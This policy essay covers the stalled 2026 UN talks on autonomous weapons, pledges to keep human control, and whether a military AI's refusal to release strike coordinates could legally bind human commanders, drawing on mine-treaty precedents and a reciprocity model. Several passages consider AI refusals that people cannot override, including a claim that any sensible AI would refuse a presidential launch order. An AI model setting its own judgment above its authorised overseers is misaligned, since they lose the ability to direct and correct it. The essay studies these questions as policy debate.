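States negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. More than 100 states wanted a new binding law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year.

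Russia blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November. It later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold points out that the instrument's contents and legal status remain unsettled, so opponents can delay again when a later meeting considers whether to make it binding.

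The November decision therefore does not bind any army. Even if the instrument becomes binding, it would probably not cover most software that proposes targets to commanders, because its subject is autonomous weapons. The states that want binding rules could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as others did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the Russian veto, but Russia and the United States could decline to join.

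In 2023, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that people can trigger and those whose effects their users cannot predict. It would limit the rest by target, place, duration and number of attacks. These are limits on what states may build and use, and some could be hardcoded. The ICRC also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

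In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. An unwritten promise to involve humans does not stop those humans from raising a casualty limit.

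### Does any rule let the machine refuse?

Nearly all these texts protect a person's power to stop the machine, but hardly any would prevent a person from overriding the machine's block.

| Text | What it does for human control | Can the machine's block bind a person? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract | Rules out independent control of some weapons | Perhaps, if the model refuses and the government cannot demand a change |
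| Microsoft's draft code | The model accepts shutdown | It must not work around its rules, but people can change them |
| Directive 3000.09 | Keeps human judgement over force | Only until the operator gives further input |
| Gillibrand's bill | Sends doubtful outputs to a person | Only until that person has reviewed them |
| Senate defence bill | People can intervene, end an attack or take manual control | No such provision reported |
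| UN draft of December 2025 | States can deactivate the weapon | It limits the weapon's targets and area, without requiring a lock against the state |

The ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has supporters in both American parties, and it restricts only the AI. A president could still order a launch that any sensible AI system would refuse. Anthropic's prohibitions did restrict the customer, but through a contract, and they did not depend on Claude recognising an unlawful strike and blocking it.

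Gillibrand's bill is a partial counterexample. If the software's identification of the object in the courtyard as a launcher is uncertain, the brigade can't proceed with the strike until someone has reviewed the output. But the reviewer can approve the strike, and the limit of ten may stop a strike even when the identification is certain.

Some of the proposed wording could make a non-overridable constraint harder to build. The Senate's version would train staff to "question, override, or disengage military AI system outputs". A refusal to release coordinates is an output, so a general could argue that the law entitles his officers to override it. The bill's definition of ultimate human responsibility supports a narrower reading, because it refers to the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". A commander who cannot force a strike can still do all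 three. Congress could settle the matter by stating that the duty to allow human control covers stopping an attack but not forcing one.

Much older weapons provide clearer counterexamples. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbids free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under discussion in Geneva, sets a similar rule for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the protocol.

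The soldier who places such a mine cannot extend its life afterward, even if it is still useful. States have already agreed in law to a built-in limit that the user cannot override. This limit requires only a clock and a battery that runs down, and the mine doesn't have to identify who is nearby. The rule also does not enforce itself, since a state can manufacture mines without the mechanism.

### Why would a state bind itself?

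The civilians whom a casualty threshold protects usually live in another country. A state that adopts one unilaterally accepts a military disadvantage mainly for the benefit of foreigners, while its rival remains free to strike as it likes. This is the most serious political objection to locking the limit, and appealing to the suffering of the people in the apartment block does not answer it.

Reciprocity might. Suppose each year of a rival's restraint is worth b to a state, because fewer of its own civilians die, and its own restraint costs c. If b is greater than c, both states are better off when both keep the limit. But each would do better still by cheating while the other complies. If the rival abandons its limit for good after discovering the cheating, and discovery takes k years, honesty is worthwhile only when

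c ≤ b × δᵏ

Here δ is how much the state values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If δ is 0.9 and discovery takes one year, a state will keep a constraint as long as it loses no more by doing so than 90 percent of what it gains from the rival's constraint. If discovery takes ten years, the limit falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

The formula greatly simplifies how two governments behave, but it helps explain why software is hard to regulate by treaty. A rival can raise a number in its software from ten to thirty without doing anything a satellite could photograph, so k may be large. Inspection hardware like that proposed for AI chips is meant to reduce k. The value of δ also falls when a government fears losing a war, because benefits next year mean little to a state that may not exist by then. And the bargain offers a government nothing when its enemy is an armed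 group with no such weapons to restrain, as in many recent wars.

The old rules on mines were easier to accept because following them took away little military advantage. A drifting mine can sink the ships of the navy that laid it, and scattered mines can block an army's own advance, so mines that deactivate after a month often suit the force that laid them. Some protective constraints are similar, since making a missile turn away from ambulances would prevent very few useful strikes. A limit of ten deaths per target would prevent many more, so a rival's refusal to adopt one would give a government a stronger reason to refuse too.

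A government can also gain from restraint even if its enemy doesn't reciprocate. It may want to stop its brigades from making decisions that it will have to defend in public. Just Security argues that blindness to civilians puts America's legitimacy at risk, along with its military and intelligence cooperation with other countries. An ally that supplies the locations of launchers may stop doing so after a strike hits a school. These reasons favour a constraint that the central government can override but commanders can't.

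Ministers would need a different motive to bind the government itself, such as distrust of how they or their successors will behave in the first days of a war. In peacetime they could pass a law under which only parliament may raise the casualty limit. The Israeli high command raised its standard limit to twenty within hours of the attack on 7 October 2023. A parliament can also meet quickly in an emergency, and it may be just as angry as the generals. But ministers would have to present the new limit to members, including the opposition, who could ask how many deaths it would permit.
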